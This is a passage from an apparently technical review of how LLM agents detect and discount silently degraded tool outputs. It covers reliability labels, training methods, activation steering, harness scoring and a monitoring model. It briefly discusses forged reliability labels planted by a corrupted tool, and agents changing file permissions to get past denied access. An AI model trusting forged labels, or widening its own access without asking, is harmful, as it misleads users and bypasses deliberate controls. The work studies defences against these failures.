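Yang and colleagues tested labels on an actual tool in their web-search experiment with altered results. They added a reliability field to each result and told the agent to consider it when choosing an answer. The table shows the average adoption rate over six models.

| Label on the search results | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Low | 70.3% |
| High | 74.9% |
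| 0.10 | 71.5% |
| 0.50 | 71.8% |
| 0.95 | 73.7% |

The labelled conditions also included the instruction, so comparing them with unlabelled results does not isolate the effect of the label. For GPT-OSS-20B, adoption fell from 81.4% to 74.6% even when the results were labelled "High", so the instruction probably caused much of the reduction in that model. Comparing "Low" with "High" avoids this problem because both conditions had the same instruction. On questions where the wrong answer reached the agent under both labels, adoption was 4.4 points lower with "Low".

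When the researchers left out the instruction, adoption was 73.8% for "Low" and 74.6% for "High", and no label had a statistically significant average effect. Numeric labels from 0.10 to 0.95 also had a smaller effect than the words "Low" and "High". Naming a source hardly mattered. With the instruction, adoption was 72.2% for results labelled Reuters and 72.0% for those labelled Reddit.

Some of this adoption may be reasonable, since every result in a condition carried the same label, so the agent couldn't choose a better-rated one. It could still have told the user about the low rating.

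### Three instructions and their costs

Yang and colleagues also tried three general instructions that require no knowledge of a tool's reliability. COMPARE told the agent to check the output against the task's requirements and what it already knew. VERIFY told it to look for independent evidence when the output conflicted with either, by making a different request instead of repeating the first. DISCLOSE told it to describe any unresolved conflict to the user and give the basis for each claim.

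The table shows the average change over six models, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is the change in accuracy when the tool was right, and the second is the change in adoption when it was wrong.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPARE | −3.3, −5.3 | −4.5, −9.8 | +0.2, −9.0 |
| VERIFY | −0.1, −4.0 | +1.8, −4.0 | +0.1, −9.8 |
| DISCLOSE | −0.9, −2.9 | −1.8, −1.0 | +0.1, −1.6 |

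COMPARE prevented the most errors with web search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents reject or overlook correct information. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. Even if every avoided error in web search became a correct answer, which is optimistic, COMPARE would raise overall accuracy only if the results were wrong more than 38% of the time. Under the same assumption, it would lower accuracy by about three percentage points with a 95% reliable tool and leave it roughly unchanged with a 60% reliable one. COMPARE therefore suits a tool already suspected of being unreliable better than it suits permanent use, unless adopting an error does much more harm than missing a correct answer.

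In web search, COMPARE lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy on correct results from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models changed by less than one point. The altered answer reached Qwen3-30B on only 204 of 418 questions, compared with about 378 per run without the instruction, so it apparently skipped many searches. It seems to have relied only on its own knowledge, which the instruction had asked it to consult.

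VERIFY is the safer default because it did not measurably reduce accuracy with any of the three tools. But it requires extra calls, and a second search through a faulty tool may return the same error. Its effect also varied widely. With the code executor, GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, while Gemma-4-31B's stayed at about 20%.

Adoption is a poor measure of DISCLOSE, because an agent that gives the tool's answer with a warning to the user still counts as adopting it. Even so, the instruction did not reliably reduce reliance. With the sub-agent, Muse-Glimmer-30B's adoption of false claims rose from 49.9% to 61.5%.

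None of these instructions had nearly as large an effect as Ye's instruction to switch tools after a failed call. But when an error is silent, the agent has to detect it before it can follow an instruction about it.

### A record in place of a rating

A developer can also show the agent a tool's past results and let it judge for itself. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) uses a similar method to study how models weigh spiritual and scientific testimony. The prompt describes an invented village where two people forecast the river level each week. A 20-week log shows each forecast beside the outcome. One person was right 18 times and the other 10.

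All six models used the log. They rated a new river forecast as more likely to be true when the better forecaster made it, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each forecaster's record gives reliabilities of 86% and 50%. If the river was equally likely to rise or fall, the ratings should then differ by about 36 points. The models averaged 29 points, much closer to the ideal than the small models came with a stated percentage. However, Guan used larger models and a different task, so this doesn't prove that a log works better than a stated percentage.

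The models also had to decide how far a forecaster's record on rivers applied to other subjects. Five of the six trusted the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more on the natural causes of local events, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, but at most six points more on explanations that involved spirits. The sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, barely extended the record beyond river forecasts.

Llama's caution may be the better approach with tools. A stock lookup that has been accurate on item counts may be inaccurate on delivery dates, so a tool's record should show which kinds of query it covers.

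The result also depended on how the forecasters explained their method. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, the advantage on natural causes shrank by 5 to 18 points, although the log was the same. A tool's description could similarly affect how an agent interprets the tool's record. Guan's forecasters had fixed success rates, so the experiment does not show whether models would notice a record that was getting worse.

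### When evidence contradicts what the agent was told

Later results may contradict what an agent has been told about a tool's reliability. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) examined how models handle a description that may be wrong. In one test, the prompt lists up to four numbers that scatter around an unknown average, and the model predicts the next one. The prompt also describes the average, for example as drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 510 and a standard deviation of 10. If the description is certainly true, it is as informative as 36 more numbers.

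The prompt then gives a 10% chance that the description is wrong, in which case the average could be any whole number from 100 to 999. A good reasoner relies on the description if the numbers are near 510 and abandons it if they are around 800.

The researchers measured a description's value as the number of extra examples that would improve the model's predictions by the same amount. When the description has a 10% chance of being wrong, its value is 5.0 for an ideal reasoner. The value is only 0.3 for a reasoner that never revises its initial 90% trust in the description, because it keeps relying on wrong descriptions. With reasoning enabled, the value was 5.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.8 for GPT-6 Sol and 3.2 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Without reasoning, it was about 1 for Opus and GPT-6 Sol. Strong models can therefore revise a stated reliability when the evidence contradicts it, but they need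 to reason through the problem first.

The models also needed to know what would be true if the description was wrong. In another version, the prompt gave a 50% chance that the description was wrong and said only that the average would then be "unknown". The researchers measured how each model's reliance on the description changed with how well the numbers supported it. A score of 1 means reliance rose and fell with the evidence as it should, and 0 means it didn't respond. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.01, Haiku 0.22 and Opus 0.30. When the prompt replaced "unknown" with a range of 100 to 999, all three scored between 0.96 and 0.99.

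The vaguer prompt has no single correct answer, because the calculation depends on what the model assumes about the unknown average. But any definite assumption would give the evidence some weight, and GPT-6 Sol's reliance hardly changed. This suggests that a warning such as "this tool may be outdated" gives an agent too little information. A better warning would also describe how the tool behaves when outdated, for example that the stock lookup is right about 60% of the time and tends to list sold-out items as available.

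Nguyen and colleagues found similar behaviour with a description in ordinary words. Models read a note about a sorting rule, were told the note had a 50% chance of being wrong, and sorted messages into two folders. The study compared their predictions with those of two reasoners, one that revised its trust in the note and one that kept it at 50%. Where the two reasoners' predictions clearly differed, Haiku's were closer to the first reasoner's in 90% of cases after two sorted examples and in 99% after four. For GPT-6 Sol with reasoning, the figures were 77% and 87%.

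In both experiments, the doubtful statement described the task rather than a tool's accuracy, and one short prompt contained everything the model needed. In practice, an agent would have to collect the evidence over many calls and remember to compare it with the label.

### Stale, wrong and forged labels

The main objection to reliability labels is that a silent change makes them wrong. If the stock lookup is labelled 95% reliable and the copy job then fails, the label stays at 95%, and an agent that fully trusts the label might dismiss the cancelled orders as bad luck. A label can warn the agent only after someone else has detected the change. It can also be wrong from the start if the provider measured accuracy on easier queries than the agent sends.

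One reply is that the agent can treat the label as another uncertain source. Suppose it gives a 90% probability that the 95% figure is current. If not, it considers every reliability from 0 to 100% equally likely. It then checks ten answers:

- If nine are correct, the probability that the label is current rises to 97%, and the estimated reliability stays at about 95%.
- If only six are correct, the probability that the label is current falls to 9%, and the estimated reliability drops to about 62%.

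The estimate can drop this far because the agent allows for the label being out of date. An agent that treated the label as equivalent to 20 earlier results, 19 of them correct, would still estimate 83% accuracy after seeing six correct answers in ten.

Without feedback, however, the agent can't tell whether the label is current, and a more precise label doesn't help much. Nguyen and colleagues prove a version of this for their prediction task. If a description is relevant with probability p, the best prediction from it alone has at least 1 − p² of the squared error of a prediction made without it. At p = 0.9, at least 19% of the squared error remains, even if the description gives the exact answer when relevant.

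Labels should therefore carry a date. If the agent assumes a 1% chance per day that a tool changes, a label that was correct when written has about a 74% chance of still being current after 30 days. The agent also needs to know which queries the label is based on and how many results support it, for the same reasons that apply to a track record.

Forged labels are a harder problem, because whoever controls a tool's output may also control a label that arrives with it. If a corrupted source's output is always labeled "High", that label is no evidence that the source is sound. A "Low" label remains informative, since a forger has little reason to use it. The models that respond best to accurate labels are also the easiest to mislead with false ones. In Ravikiran and Vohra's test, a stated reliability of 90% misled Gemma far more often than GPT-5.4. A harness can reduce this risk by writing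 the labels from its own records and placing them outside the tool's output, where the tool can't alter them.

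## Can agents be trained to discount bad outputs?

Most of the instructions and labels changed agents' behaviour only modestly. A developer can also change the model's weights by training it to discount bad outputs. In theory this should work, provided that the tools' reliability varies during training.

### How training can produce Bayesian updating

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain how a neural network with memory can come to behave like a Bayesian reasoner, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it. For a tool, the training would repeat four steps:

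1. Clear the network's memory and draw a hidden condition at random, such as the tool's reliability.
2. Generate a sequence of correct and wrong outputs under that condition.
3. Have the network predict each result from the earlier ones, with a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total penalty.

The network never sees the hidden condition, so it has to infer what to expect from the earlier results. The lowest average penalty comes from predicting

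P(next result given past) = sum over conditions of P(condition given past) × P(next result given condition and past)

This is the Bayesian prediction, with prior probabilities equal to how often the developer drew each condition during training. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network updates its prediction using its memory.

Ortega and colleagues demonstrated this with a network of 20 memory cells, trained on sequences of ten tosses from coins with different biases. An ideal predictor needs only the counts of heads and tails, and adds one to each before calculating the odds. The network's memory states formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to tasks where the network also chooses actions. They found that trained and ideal agents behaved alike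 and had a similar computational structure.

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) studied a problem close to silent change. It trained neural networks to predict sequences of zeros and ones in which the probability of a one jumped at unannounced points. On 10,000 sequences of 256 digits, a trained network predicted about as well as the best possible method for that pattern of jumps, and it adapted quickly after each jump. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also learned to approximate the best possible predictions.

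Genewein and colleagues also prove that a model without memory can't in general match the Bayesian prediction, however powerful it is. If a harness discards a tool's record between tasks, training can't make up for the loss.

The theory requires that the network can represent the ideal solution and that training fully converges on it, conditions that *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates. Nobody can guarantee either for a large language model. Ortega and colleagues add that behaviour on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network generalises, which matters for agents that work through long sessions.

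### What an agent learns from dependable tools

An agent can learn to expect only the kinds of failure it saw in training, because the training frequencies act as its prior. Suppose every stock lookup in training is 95% reliable. An error then doesn't help predict whether the next output is correct, so the best strategy is to trust every lookup equally, regardless of earlier errors. Under this prior, the agent should assign zero probability to degradation even after two errors in a row, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

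Suppose that some training episodes use a lookup that is only 60% reliable throughout. If the first two results in an episode are wrong, an ideal agent puts the probability that it has the bad lookup at 6% when such episodes are one in 1,000, and at 94% when they are one in five.

To learn the two-state filter's quick response to silent change, an agent must also be trained on episodes in which reliability changes partway through. If every lookup in training stays good or bad for a whole episode, the agent learns that reliability never changes within one. After 200 checked calls with 10 errors, it is almost certain that its lookup is good. If the lookup then degrades, the agent needs about 120 more checks before it considers the bad state as likely as the good one.

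If agents' training used mostly dependable tools, the high adoption rates reported earlier are roughly what this argument predicts.

### Four ways of training on wrong search results

Yang and colleagues tested whether common training methods reduce reliance on wrong search results. They trained three models on made-up search results, then tested them on the 418 questions from their main web-search experiment.

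Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example runs. One version used 194 successful runs with correct results, so it taught the model only to use good information. A "recovery" version added 64 runs in which Qwen3-30B had resisted a wrong result. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In each of the 327 pairs used, both answers came after the same wrong result, and the preferred one resisted it. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0, and each question appeared once with correct search results and once with corrupted ones.

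The table shows the changes in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is the change in accuracy when the search results were correct, and the second is the change in adoption when they were wrong.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.2, −1.2 | −11.0, +12.1 | −7.2, −6.1 |
| Supervised, with recovery | −2.2, −4.5 | −8.9, +9.7 | −3.6, +4.4 |
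| DPO | −1.7, −4.8 | −0.7, −1.4 | −0.2, −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7, −2.5 | +0.2, +2.4 | 0.0, +0.8 |

DPO was the only method that lowered adoption in all three models, but the reduction was clearly distinguishable from zero only for Qwen. GRPO preserved accuracy and had no clear effect on adoption. Supervised fine-tuning lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy and raised its adoption. Qwen wrote the training examples for all three models, so part of this damage may come from imitating another model's style.

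Yang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation with Gemma-4-12B. The model wrote its own answers after a fixed search result, and training moved its word probabilities towards those of a teacher model. They trained three versions, with 10%, 25% or 80% of the search results corrupted. Accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, while adoption rose slightly, from 79.1% to between 80.6% and 82.2%. The wrong answer also reached the distilled models on far fewer questions (91 to 180, compared with 359 before training), so the adoption rates before and after training are based on different sets of questions.

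These experiments used only a few hundred examples each, and larger ones might do better. GRPO may also have had little to learn from. It compares four answers to each prompt, and if all four adopt the wrong result, they get the same score and provide no training signal. With adoption rates of 67% to 83% before training, this probably happened often.

The training was also limited because each example gave the model one set of search results and no evidence about earlier results from the same tool. A model could learn to compare a result with what it knows or to be more suspicious in general, but it couldn't learn to notice that a tool had become worse.

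### Wrong outputs leave a trace inside the model

A model's internal activity often differs between correct and wrong tool outputs, even when the model accepts both. Yang and colleagues recorded the activity of three models just after the code executor returned its first result. They fitted a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activity, to distinguish correct numbers the model had accepted from wrong ones it had accepted. Given one random case of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly with probability 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B.

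This does not prove that the models "knew" the numbers were wrong. Many of the corrupted numbers had the wrong sign or were many times too large or small. The probe may also have picked up side effects of the corruption. For example, if the agent's code rounds its result, multiplying the printed number could leave extra digits. A stale stock count has no such oddities, so a probe might not detect it.

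The researchers next tried to use the difference to change the models' behaviour. For each model, they calculated the average change in activity from correct to corrupted outputs on 200 problems. They then added a multiple of this change to the model's activity while it worked on 100 other problems, a technique called steering. The table shows the results without steering and at three steering strengths. Each cell gives accuracy with correct outputs, then adoption and accuracy with wrong ones.

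| Strength | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 58%, 23% | 100%, 46%, 28% | 100%, 28%, 17% |
| 0.25 | 100%, 45%, 29% | 99%, 42%, 29% | 99%, 25%, 7% |
| 0.5 | 99%, 40%, 18% | 96%, 39%, 28% | 95%, 29%, 7% |
| 1 | 10%, 3%, 2% | 87%, 31%, 27% | 24%, 23%, 10% |

Gentle steering helped Qwen, which adopted fewer wrong numbers and solved slightly more problems. GPT-OSS-20B adopted fewer wrong numbers without solving more problems, partly because more of its runs ended without a usable answer. At full strength, all three models lost accuracy even when the tool outputs were correct. Steering Gemma in the opposite direction at strength 0.5 raised its accuracy from 17% to 36% when the outputs were wrong, but hardly changed how often it adopted the wrong numbers. Steering along a direction that separates good outputs from bad ones therefore does not necessarily make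 a model reject the bad ones.

### Learning whom to trust from a history

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, January 2026) came closer to training on track records. In its task, an agent answers a question after seeing how several other models, called peers, answered it and how they answered earlier questions. The simplest version has five earlier questions and two peers, one always right and the other always wrong.

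Small models trained with GRPO to answer correctly did well on this task, but they mostly ignored the history and chose the more convincing argument. The researchers showed this by swapping the peers' reliability on the final question, so that the previously reliable peer was wrong and the other was right. When the peers' reasoning was visible, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, and on coding problems it rose from 86.5% to 89.2%.

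Epistemic Context Learning makes it harder to ignore the history by dividing the work into two stages:

1. The agent sees only the history and writes a profile of the peers. It can't see the current question or the peers' answers to it.
2. The agent sees the profile, the current question and the peers' answers, and then answers. It no longer sees the history itself.

In one version, the profile is a free-form summary, and both stages get a reward only for a correct final answer. In the other, the profile must name the most trustworthy peer. The first stage gets a reward of 1 for the right name and 0 otherwise, while the second stage still gets its reward for a correct final answer.

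When the peers showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on the maths problems rose from 86.5% with single-stage training to 94.6% with the free summary and 100% with the naming reward. When the peers gave only their answers, accuracy was 73.0%, 75.7% and 81.1%, respectively.

The naming reward depended on separating training into stages. When Zhou and colleagues added it to single-stage training, accuracy on the answers-only maths problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. The reliable peer was also right on the current question, so the model could guess that peer's name from the current answers and earn the reward without studying the history.

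The main tests used four peers and harder questions. In the adversarial version, one peer was always right and the other three defended wrong answers. With answers only, the naming version raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions from 84.4% to 97.8%. This model had no training from the researchers, so the whole gain came from the two-stage prompts. Training added little for Qwen 3-4B on these questions but raised Qwen 3-8B from 70.0% to 83.3%.

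The history contains the peers' earlier answers but not the correct answers, so the agent has to judge the peers by its own knowledge. That works when the earlier questions are easy for it. Qwen 3-4B named the reliable peer 96.7% of the time on the general-knowledge questions, but only 52.5% on difficult science questions, where guessing would give 25%.

### What happens when the trusted peer fails

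A model that has learned to use history depends on its peers staying the same, so swapping their roles can hurt it more than a model that ignores history. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues report large performance drops in the swap test for their final method. The table covers the naming version on the general-knowledge questions with answers only. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how often swaps could occur before the agent would do better without the history, assuming that swaps don't affect an agent that never sees the history.

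| Model | Without history | With history, no swap | With history, after a swap | Break-even share of swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% | 65% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% | 45% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% | 43% |

With the free summary, Gemini 3 Flash fell further, from 96.7% to 46.7%, and its break-even share was about 25%. On the science questions, the naming version fell from 97.5% to 35.0%, and its break-even share was 16%. These figures are rough because the two test sets have only 90 and 40 questions.

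The researchers reasonably interpret the drops as evidence that the models use the history. But the drops don't show that the models were wrong to use it. The swap happens after a perfect record, on the one question that counts, so even an ideal reasoner would often follow the wrong peer. If swaps are rare, using the history is still better on average.

The test ends too early to show what the agent does next, which is the more important question for silent change. The problem is small if the agent loses trust after one or two visible failures, but serious if it keeps following the same peer. The naming version may make recovery harder because its profile gives a name but no counts, so the second stage can't tell a peer with a perfect record from one that is only slightly ahead.

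Zhou and colleagues leave sudden changes as an open problem, but they tried a partial remedy in which the agent first works out its own answer, then considers it alongside the profile and the peers' answers. On science questions that every peer got wrong, with the naming version and answers only, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 55.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 45.0% to 65.0% for DeepSeek V3.2. Both models also did slightly better when the reliable peer was right. Zhou and colleagues also suggest adding misleading cases to the training.

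### Training with random faults

Robotics researchers often train a robot in simulations with randomly varied friction, lighting and other conditions, so that it is more likely to work in the real world. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to tools in *AgentRobustBench*. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 4,000 tasks with deliberate faults, such as typos in the user's request, duplicate tools with the same name, and misleading descriptions of a tool's speed or cost. They compared it with a model trained the same way on clean tasks.

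The training included no tools that failed while running, but in one part of the test the first tool call returned an error, such as a timeout or a refusal, and the agent had to try again. These errors lowered accuracy by 31.5 percentage points for the model trained without faults and by 23.1 points for the model trained with them, a drop about 27% smaller. The two models were about equally accurate on clean tasks.

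The improvement came from persistence. After an error, the cleanly trained model failed to make another call in 380 runs, compared with about 240 for the model trained on faults. But the fault-trained model made a wrong call in more runs, about 462 compared with 428. Persistence helps after a timeout but not with a lasting silent fault. All the errors in this part of the test were loud, and each task was short, so the results provide little evidence about discounting.

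Another comparison suggests that training should include the faults an agent is meant to handle. On tasks with misleading descriptions, accuracy was 18.8% after training without faults, 23.0% after training on other kinds of faults, and 30.3% when misleading descriptions were added to those faults without changing the number of training tasks.

### What the training data would need

Training an agent to respond to silent change would require episodes long enough for a tool to establish a track record and then depart from it. Some tools should stay reliable throughout, and others should degrade suddenly or gradually, by different amounts and at unpredictable times. The tools' names and output formats should not reveal which ones will fail, or the agent may learn to use those clues instead of the track record, much as the single-stage models guessed the reliable peer from the current answers.

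During training, feedback on earlier outputs has to appear in the agent's context. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues based the reward on the correct answer but never showed the model whether earlier outputs had been right. The feedback should also be as incomplete and late as it is in practice, where cancelled orders reveal only some of the stock lookup's errors.

Some tools should also recover during training. An agent that has only seen permanent failures will learn to abandon a failed tool for good. The agent needs a reward that covers the whole episode to learn to check abandoned tools occasionally, because each check uses a tool call now and any benefit comes later.

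The reward must penalise rejecting sound outputs as well as trusting bad ones. The DPO pairs contained only wrong search results, so a model could satisfy all of them by rejecting every result. Rewarding correct final answers avoids this problem if sound tools are common enough in training. Suppose the agent is right 70% of the time on its own, and the lookup is right 95% of the time when sound and 60% when degraded. The table shows the agent's accuracy under three strategies.

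| Share of calls with a sound lookup | Always follow it | Always ignore it | Follow it only when sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.5% | 70% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 70% | 82.5% |
| 20% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

When degraded lookups are rare, discounting them perfectly adds only one percentage point to accuracy, so training gives the agent little reason to learn it. When they are very common, ignoring every lookup works better than trusting every one, so the agent may learn to distrust them all. An even mix of degraded and sound lookups gives a stronger training signal, but the agent would expect far more failures than it will encounter in use.

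A developer could include extra training episodes in which tools degrade, and give each one less weight so that the agent doesn't learn to expect changes more often than they occur. The developer could also vary the rate of change between episodes, so that the agent learns to estimate it from the record instead of assuming a fixed rate.

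## What can be done when a tool is in doubt?

An agent that doubts a tool can give its output less weight, check the output, consult a second source, or send the tool a query whose answer the agent already knows. It can also pass the output on with a warning, or stop. The best choice depends on the resources each option requires and on how much harm a mistake would do.

### When is a check worth its cost?

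Let q be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss if the agent acts on a wrong output, and M the loss if it declines to act on a correct one. Without a check, the expected loss is qL if the agent acts and (1 − q)M if it declines, and the agent should choose the smaller. A perfect check avoids both losses, so the expected loss it prevents is

min(qL, (1 − q)M)

The agent should make the check if it costs no more than this and fits within the remaining budget of money, time or tool calls.

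Suppose the stock lookup returns "yes" for an item that had a 20% chance of being in stock, and sending a worker to check the shelf costs 2 dollars. In the first case, a customer wants to reserve the item for collection. If the item is missing, the shop cancels the reservation and gives the customer a 5-dollar voucher. If the agent refuses to reserve an item that is there, the shop loses 20 dollars in profit. In the second case, the agent has to book a courier for 200 dollars, with no refund if the item is missing. If the agent refuses an order that the shop could have delivered, the shop loses 60 dollars in profit.

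| State of the lookup | Chance that the item is missing | Loss a check prevents: reservation | Loss a check prevents: courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (95% reliable) | 17% | $0.87 | $35 |
| 20% chance that it has degraded | 35% | $1.76 | $39 |
| Degraded (60% reliable) | 73% | $3.64 | $16 |

For the reservation, the check is worth 2 dollars only if the item is at least 40% likely to be missing, which corresponds to a suspicion of about 27% before the call. For the courier, the check is worth making even when the agent fully trusts the lookup. The check prevents less loss if the lookup has certainly degraded, because the agent would then refuse the order anyway.

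A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. Suppose the agent has a 20% suspicion of the lookup and can ask a second catalogue that is 80% reliable and errs independently. For the courier, the agent would book after a "yes" and refuse after a "no", so asking prevents an expected loss of about 17 dollars. For the reservation, reserving the item is still the better choice after a "no", so asking isn't worth even ten cents. If the catalogue reads the same database as the lookup, asking it is worthless in both cases.

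The formula covers a single decision, so it undervalues checks on a tool that the agent will use again. Looking at the shelf also shows whether the lookup was right, which affects how much weight every later answer should get. An agent with many calls ahead should therefore sometimes make a check that the present item alone doesn't justify. If the worker has time for only ten checks an hour, most should go to courier orders.

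### Queries with a known answer

The agent can also test the tool by asking about an item whose stock it already knows. Each answer changes the agent's suspicion as much as a shipped or cancelled order would. If the agent starts with a suspicion of 20%, five right answers in a row lower it to under 3%, while two wrong answers in five raise it to 80%.

Five right answers to such queries raise the chance that the customer's item is in stock only from 65% to 80%, whereas a look at the shelf shows whether it is there. But the agent can run these queries without a customer or an order, and without waiting for feedback. They can also test the lookup's "no" answers, which customers' orders rarely do.

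If the job that copies warehouse counts has stopped, the lookup will still give the right answer for a product that the shop discontinued years ago, so a good test uses items whose stock changed within the last day. The test should also resemble the agent's real queries, since a fault in one filter doesn't affect queries that leave the filter out. Repeating the same few queries is risky because the tool may return stored answers to them. If the provider sends different callers to different servers, as in the Claude incident of 2025, a test from one account can pass while another account gets degraded answers.

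### Warning the user or stopping

Sometimes the agent has no way to check a tool's output, or no check worth making. It can then help to warn the user, who may know things the agent doesn't. A customer who lives next door to the shop loses little if the item is missing, while one who has to drive for two hours would rather phone first. The agent should say what the problem is, for example that several recent orders for listed items have failed. If it adds the same caution to every answer, users can't tell which answers are doubtful.

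Agents rarely give such warnings unprompted. Kaynar and colleagues added a short instruction telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Across all faults, it lowered the share of runs with a fabricated answer from 17.3% to 13.7% and hardly changed the share with a correct answer. But the instruction doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed missing data. When a tool had returned only part of the data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%.

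Refusing to act is better when acting could do much more harm. In the courier example with a 20% suspicion, the expected loss is 71 dollars for booking without a check and 39 dollars for refusing.

An agent may also be able to repair a fault. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed agents to change the permissions of files they couldn't read, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct results on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. In a real system, someone may have denied access on purpose, so an agent should ask before changing the permissions.

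### What the harness can do

A model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the harness stores it. The harness can keep a single record of the lookup's performance across all customers, so that a cancelled order in one conversation counts as evidence about the lookup in the next. It can also run scheduled queries whose answers are already known. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 95% to 60% takes about 12 checked answers, so one query every ten minutes would reveal the drop in about two hours, even if no customer ordered anything.

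Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues) recommends retesting agents at regular intervals "to detect silent degradation". A harness can retest a tool in the same way after an update, by sending it a stored set of queries and comparing its answers with those of the previous version. With 50 queries, a lookup that is 95% reliable makes two or three errors, and one that is 60% reliable makes about 20. A fall to 90% would produce about five errors, which could easily be chance. If the harness has only the old answers and none known to be correct, a difference shows that the tool has changed but not whether it has become worse.

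The harness can then put dated counts and a description of the errors in the model's context. But labels have changed agents' behaviour only slightly, so the harness may be more effective if it withholds the tool or offers a better one.

### AnyAct: a reliability score for each tool

*AnyAct* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that works in this second way. Before each task, it selects a short list of tools from a large collection. It ranks the tools by how well their descriptions match the task, multiplied by a reliability score. The score therefore affects which tools the model can choose from.

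The harness calculates the score from each tool's history, which it keeps across tasks. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. The harness records whether each call ran successfully and keeps a sliding window of the last 100 calls.
2. A tool with fewer than three calls has a score of 1. This "cold start" rule protects new tools from early bad luck.
3. After that, the score starts at 1 if at least 40% of the calls in the window succeeded. Below 40% it falls in proportion, down to 0.2 for a tool with no successes.
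4. The harness subtracts 0.1 after three failures in a row and another 0.1 for each further failure, up to 0.3. The score never goes below 0.2.

The window alone would react slowly to a sudden breakdown after a long good record, and the consecutive-failure count only partly corrects this. Suppose a tool has succeeded 100 times and then fails on every call. Its score drops to 0.9 after three failures and 0.7 after five. It then stays at 0.7 until more than 60 of the last 100 calls have failed, and it takes about 85 failures to reach 0.2. A new tool's score drops to 0.2 as soon as its first three calls fail.

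Xu and colleagues tested AnyAct on *LiveMCPBench*, a benchmark of everyday tasks with 527 tools, and compared it with a version without reliability scores. DeepSeek-V3 graded all the results, including its own.

| Model | Tasks solved without scores | Tasks solved with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.3% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.6% | 77.4% |

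Some of these large gains may come from keeping agents away from failing tools. In one example, a web-search tool had failed on all 38 of its calls because of a rate limit. For a news task, its score moved it from first place to 18th, which left it off the list of 15 tools. The agent used other news sources and made no failed calls.

Demotion also had a drawback. With three of the four models, the agent failed some tasks when the harness used scores, even though it had solved them without scores. Xu and colleagues think this was probably because the harness had demoted unreliable tools that had no substitute. For such a task, a tool that works half the time is better than none. A demoted tool also gets fewer calls, so the harness is less likely to detect its recovery. Scheduled known-answer queries would solve that problem.

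### Why a count of failed calls misses wrong values

In AnyAct, a call counts as a success if it runs, whether or not its output is correct. If the stock lookup returns "yes" for a sold-out item, the harness records another success, and the lookup's score stays at 1 no matter how many customers cancel their orders.

Even if the harness recorded errors correctly, a lookup that is right 60% of the time would nearly always keep its full score under these settings. Its success rate stays well above the 40% threshold, and its last three results would all be errors at only about 6% of checks. The settings suit tools that break down completely. To detect a tool that has become worse, the harness needs to compare it with its earlier record, as the CUSUM test does.

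AnyAct also stores a fingerprint of each tool's specification, a short code calculated from the tool's definition and requirements. When the fingerprint changes, the harness reassesses the tool's documentation but keeps its call history. The fingerprint cannot detect a silent change, because such a change leaves the specification as it was. When the fingerprint does change, it would still make sense to run known-answer queries and give the old history less weight.

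### A monitor that checks the final answer

The harness can also check what the agent does with an output. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor, a second and stronger model that watches the agent at work. Once a tool has returned an error, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent up to five corrections per run. When the agent submits its answer, the monitor applies four checks, the first three of them in ordinary code:

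- For a task that asks for a sum, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match.
- For other answers, the code extracts the main values and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output.
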